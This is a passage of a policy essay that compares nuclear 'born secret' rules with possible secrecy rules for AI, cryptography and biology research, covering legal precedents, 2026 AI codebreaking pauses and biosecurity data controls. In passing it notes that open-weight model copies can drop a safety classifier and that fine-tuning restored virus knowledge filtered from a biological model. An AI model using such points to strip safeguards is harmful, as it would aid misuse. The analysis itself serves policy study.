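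This arrangement reduces the danger without settling the company's legal position. The classifier flags suspicious conversations but can't determine whether a particular answer contains Restricted Data, so a user whose questions seem innocent might still receive some. It works only while the developer controls the model, because someone running an open-weight copy can leave the classifier out. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Zhang and Henderson doubt that private dealings with officials can serve more than "a handful of big labs", and they want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that smaller developers can use.

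Two later arrangements were also voluntary but broader, and neither was specifically about nuclear secrets. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes continuing access for American and British government testers. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported a federal review of OpenAI's model Astra before its release.

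### What a law on AI research would need

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher ask whether the government could classify AI research itself. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. They compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They call the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for controlling sensitive research, including research done outside government.

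They are less clear about which part of the precedent to copy. They mostly describe agencies with the power to classify certain kinds of research, but they also imagine frontier AI research that is "born secret". If an agency has to act first, a researcher can publish before it does. A born-secret rule would forbid that, but Congress would have to define the secret research in advance, and researchers would have to apply the definition to new ideas.

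Either version needs a new statute, because no agency now has clear authority to classify AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. President Biden based an order on AI partly on the Defense Production Act, but that law exists to secure supplies for national defense, not to restrict information. Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt the new system from ordinary rulemaking. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule and another 90 to review the final one, with a public comment period in between, so a definition of dangerous research could be out of date before it took effect.

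The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle. Courts protect academic research as speech, and an order against publishing it would be a classic prior restraint. Under the Pentagon Papers standard, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 it had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons can do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of destruction by AI. They also found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of speculative risks, even existential ones.

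Events in 2026 make that remark less of an obstacle. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic later restricted access to their models' codebreaking findings. The government could now give a court better evidence of what AI can do. But the legal standard concerns the damage a particular publication would cause. A paper on a more efficient training method does no harm until someone obtains the chips, trains a model and misuses it, so a judge could doubt that the harm is immediate. A paper explaining how to break a cipher in current use would give the government a much stronger case.

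Restrictions on releasing models would be easier to defend than restrictions on papers. Courts accept a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The Court did not require proof that those organizations planned an imminent attack on the United States.

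### Who has proposed it?

The best-known report that officials were considering classifying AI research comes from two opponents of the idea, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who met senior White House staff in May 2024. Andreessen discussed the Biden administration's plans for AI that December in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In a January 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, which Mind Matters quotes, he recalled asking how the government could control AI. He said officials answered, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and added that they would do the same for mathematics or AI if they needed to. Horowitz told a similar story to AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*. He said that when he objected that restricting models meant outlawing mathematics, a White House official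 replied, "Yes, we can do that."

The two men are partners in the same firm, which invests in AI start-ups, so their accounts aren't independent. No official appears to have confirmed the remark. In Metacast's transcript, Buchanan says that he met Andreessen once and that Andreessen raised concerns about start-ups and competition. The clip the interviewer played him did not include the remark about classification, so he neither confirmed nor denied it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "I don't think it's true" in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, but he was answering Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration wanted only a few large AI companies. MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had brought up the podcast again, which publicized the story but added no evidence. The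 Biden administration's published position leaned against restrictions. By Buchanan's account, its 2024 report on open-weight models found no evidence yet that justified constraining them.

The remark exaggerates the nuclear precedent, whoever made it. The Act covered only nuclear subjects, and the Atomic Energy Commission soon left mathematics unclassified. Horowitz wonders whether secrecy explains slow progress in fundamental physics since then, but says he doesn't know what is still classified.

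Some people do want more secrecy. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that AI companies are practically handing their key secrets to China. He quotes Edward Teller's account of physicists trying to persuade Niels Bohr that they should keep fission results secret. But better security inside companies would not stop an outsider from discovering and publishing the same idea. In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a draft international agreement that would prohibit research that advances toward superhuman AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. This would go further than the Atomic Energy Act, which does not stop research itself.

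### The conditions of 1946 applied to AI

The nuclear rule was workable in 1946 because nearly all the research was already inside the government's program, the field was easy to recognize, the government controlled the material, and few outsiders could repeat the work. AI research comes closest to meeting the third condition, control of the material, because the most capable models require large amounts of computing power and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so each published improvement weakens the export controls a little, which is probably the best argument for keeping some AI research secret.

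Even so, Mark and Scher think the physical barriers to developing AI are much lower than those to building nuclear weapons. They also suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped keep the bomb from spreading, since there are no widely publicized reports of a non-state group having one. But control of uranium and plutonium could explain this just as well, and the government does not own the country's chips.

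DeepSeek's success shows how easily outsiders can find the same improvements. Its models drew worldwide attention in January 2025 because they competed with leading American systems, apparently with much less computing power. Buchanan, who defends the export controls, said its engineers were doing "exactly the same kind of algorithmic efficiency work" as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. American secrecy might have slowed DeepSeek if its engineers were learning from American papers, but it could not have stopped them from working out the methods themselves.

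The government doesn't do most AI research either. Buchanan described AI as perhaps the first revolutionary technology in a long time whose early development the government did not fund. A rule covering "all data" on AI would immediately affect companies, universities and people working at home.

Defining the field may be the worst problem. Much AI research is general mathematics, statistics and software, and researchers can't always tell which methods will matter. Congress could limit the rule to methods used in very large training runs, but the rule would then miss important ideas first tried on small models. A broad definition would cover research on how models fail and how to control them. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in one company's model might then commit a crime by warning another company about it.

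## Have cryptography and biology adopted anything like it?

No American law makes a discovery in cryptography or biology secret from the moment someone makes it. Officials in both fields have at times wanted to control private research, but they have mostly had to ask researchers to cooperate or set conditions on grants. Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, came closer to the nuclear model because one agency had a near monopoly on the subject until the 1970s.

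### How the NSA tried to restrain academics

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign communications and protects the American government's own. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. No statute made cryptographic ideas born secret, and the agency acknowledged that the two had worked without access to secrets. Even so, according to an internal history declassified in 2009, the NSA "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified".

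In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, an engineers' society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on the subject. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Meyer suggested that some members' discussions and publications might have violated American export regulations, which covered technical information as well as equipment. The regulations could apply to lectures because a talk that foreigners can attend might count as an export, according to the reasoning described in the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

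The IEEE went ahead, and some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which also describes the presentations. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress anyone's work and cited the Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. Meyer may well have written the letter on his own, but others evidently shared his view of the research.

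Like the Atomic Energy Act, the export rules applied to information because of its subject, without any official having to act first. But they restricted only what Americans told foreigners. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

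The agency had more control over inventors who wanted patents. President Carter's 1978 order protected most private research from classification, but the House Committee on Government Operations noted that it expressly did not change the Invention Secrecy Act. That spring the Patent Office had imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and on a speech scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners. An internal account quoted in *Newly unclassified NSA document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) shows that neither the NSA's research directorate nor its communications security directorate thought Nicolai's scrambler should be classified. The inventors complained publicly, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

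Inman then looked for a law that would let the government restrict publication. The Encryption Compendium, an online collection of summaries, attributes his failure to the policy aims of Congress and the Carter administration. He settled for voluntary prepublication review. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the NSA, which could ask for changes that the authors were free to refuse. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented.

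The arrangement lasted about a decade. Inman later blamed its end on the field's rapid growth, as businesses began to need encryption and far more people began working on it. Like the physicists' agreement of 1939 and 1940, the arrangement depended on a small community whose members knew one another, and the NSA had no way to penalize anyone who ignored it.

Export controls on encryption lasted longer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program abroad. A federal district court held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. The appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again.

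### The pauses of 2026

The NSA worried in the 1970s about outsiders making codes it could not break, and in 2026 about AI companies breaking codes that everyone uses.

The companies had been publishing some of their results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on two algorithms, but the attacks affected no system in use. But on December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that did affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

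Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also withholding their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency, calling the discovery new and valid.

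The companies' statement did not mention a pause in research, and the evidence for one comes mainly from unnamed people. Two of them told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Reuters via Geo News, 2026). They said Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic paused in October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied. Anthropic published papers on another branch of cryptography on November 30, but these don't refute the Reuters account because the company could have finished the work before pausing.

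The same two sources said the NSA is now considering whether to require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work. The agency might also require a first look at significant codebreaking results and limit what commercial users can ask AI models to do. The sources said it has shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the NSA intends them as formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

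None of this yet amounts to a born-secret rule, because a request isn't binding. A born-secret rule would have bound the companies from the moment a model produced the result. It would also have bound any student who reached the same result alone and whom the NSA had never contacted.

Clearances would bring the system closer to the nuclear one, because they usually come with the limits on publishing that led Howard Morland to refuse a clearance in 1979. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and no longer be able to read it. The closest nuclear parallel is probably the Atomic Energy Commission's unpaid contracts with gas centrifuge companies. The first look resembles the Atomic Energy Act's requirement that inventors report within six months.

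### Who should decide?

On a podcast broadcast on December 6, OpenAI's Sam Altman called codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to reserve for itself the decision about "who sees what when." He treated encryption as a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong, so his remarks don't support classifying AI research in general.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources made a similar point, saying that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

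This is a good argument against lasting secrecy, but a short delay could still be worthwhile. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics without these weaknesses. A bomb design stays dangerous for as long as someone can build the bomb, but this discovery will be much less dangerous once everyone has switched. It won't be harmless even then, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages they hope to read later.

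But delaying publication doesn't require halting research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordinating with security agencies over disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that people come to trust codes that have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though most cryptographers without such an interest would say the same about testing codes.

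Her argument does not fully answer one of the government's worries. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. Careful disclosure doesn't protect results from theft, but results that nobody has found can't be stolen. The case for a pause therefore depends a good deal on how well the companies guard their findings and on whether China would soon reach the same results on its own.

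The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If it saw research first, it would learn of weaknesses before most of the people who need to repair them. Castro (2026) writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the agency secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and that the government withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. That history will make it hard for the NSA to persuade researchers that it wants their results only for defense.

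### Biology stays open by default

In 1982, a National Academies panel reviewed the cryptography disputes as part of a larger study of whether open American science was helping the Soviet Union. It found that little of the damaging leakage came from universities. President Reagan largely followed the panel's advice in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which still sets the policy for federally funded science, including biology.

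The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under it, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. Otherwise the government may restrict the research only where a statute allows it, so the directive leaves the Atomic Energy Act in force. Biology research therefore stays open unless an official acts, which is the opposite of a born-secret rule. The weakness is that an official may not foresee a dangerous result when awarding the grant.

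That happened with H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about half the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both with American funding, submitted papers on versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

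The board could only advise, and its plan depended on getting the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government could not find a way to do this that complied with its export and freedom-of-information laws. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which they later extended to about a year. In February participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favored eventually publishing the papers in full.

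At the end of March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Members had learned that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than they had feared, and heard that the findings could help people monitor flu in the wild. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier obtain an export license before sending his manuscript abroad, a legal restriction that his American funders had not imposed.

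The dispute showed that publication is a late stage at which to impose control. By December 2011, reviewers and editors had read the papers, Fouchier had described his results at a conference, and anyone following the debate knew that the work had succeeded.

### Control through funding and data

Later American rules try to intervene earlier in the research, mostly through grants. A policy issued in March 2012, on the day the board's meeting opened, required agencies to review the research they funded on listed dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October 2014 the government paused new funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in December 2017, when it began reviewing proposals one by one.

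A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it within 120 days. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that could make a pathogen more harmful, until the new policy was ready. It also ended federal funding for such research in countries such as China and Iran. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The deadline passed in September without a replacement.

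These rules can stop an experiment before it produces any information to keep secret, which the Atomic Energy Act is not designed to do. But privately funded laboratories can often ignore them. The 2025 order asked officials for a strategy to cover such work, and for proposed legislation if they lacked the authority. Separate laws restrict who may hold listed pathogens, regardless of how the work is funded, but don't control what people write about the pathogens.

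AI has shifted some attention from papers to data. Biological AI models learn from genetic sequences and experimental results. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Later that year, James Black and colleagues showed that further training on sequences from such viruses could restore some of the missing ability. Filtering one model's training data is therefore a weak safeguard if anyone can download the excluded sequences.

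In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed in *Science* that access to a dataset should depend on how much it could help someone misuse AI. Their "biosecurity data levels" are modeled on the graded safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, while approved users would work with the most hazardous data in secure computing environments. The proposal is much narrower than a born-secret rule and lets vaccine researchers keep working. It does little about data that people have already copied, and someone still has to judge the hazard before the data gets out.

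### Does biology need more secrecy than the bomb?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, thinks the nuclear comparison understates the danger. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argues that once scientists publicly identify a virus capable of causing a pandemic, thousands of people with ordinary laboratory training could obtain it, because companies sell synthetic DNA. There is no scarce material like plutonium to guard, so the main barrier is not knowing which virus to make. He proposes a treaty, modeled on the nuclear test ban, to stop countries from running experiments that identify such viruses.

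In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), Gregory Lewis and colleagues likewise argue that information is replacing materials as biology's main security concern, and that existing controls are poorly suited to information. They recommend judging each result rather than imposing blanket secrecy. Researchers would anticipate hazards before the work begins, then ask how much a result would help defenders as well as attackers, and release it in the way that most favors the defenders.

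One of their cases shows why that is difficult. In 2013 scientists in California reported an apparently new botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Once other laboratories could study the strain, they found that an existing antitoxin did work, so withholding the sequence may have prolonged a false alarm.

The same knowledge supports vaccines, treatments and outbreak monitoring, and scientists and doctors in every country already have most of it. A rule covering "all data" on dangerous pathogens would make much of medicine secret. Esvelt may also overstate how easily people can use what they read. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that even state programs with money and documents struggled because they lacked hands-on skill. But the need for that skill is not a reliable long-term safeguard,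 because AI tutoring could make it easier to acquire.

The lack of a material bottleneck makes secrecy more valuable in biology and also harder to maintain, since the people who could misuse a secret are often able to discover it. Esvelt's treaty avoids part of this problem by stopping the experiment instead of hiding its result. The conditions that made the nuclear rule workable in 1946 are mostly missing in both newer fields:

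| Condition | Nuclear information in 1946 | Cryptography in 2026 | Biology in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside government | Nearly all | Some at the NSA, much in companies and universities | Little; government funds much of it but does not run it |
| Field easy to recognize | Usually | Yes for an attack on a named code, no for the mathematics behind it | Partly; the same result can serve medicine and weapons |
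| Government controls a scarce material | Yes, uranium and plutonium | No, though some attacks may need great computing power | Partly; the law restricts listed pathogens, but synthetic DNA weakens this |
| Few outsiders can repeat the work | Yes | Perhaps for a few months | No for much of it, though hands-on skill still matters |
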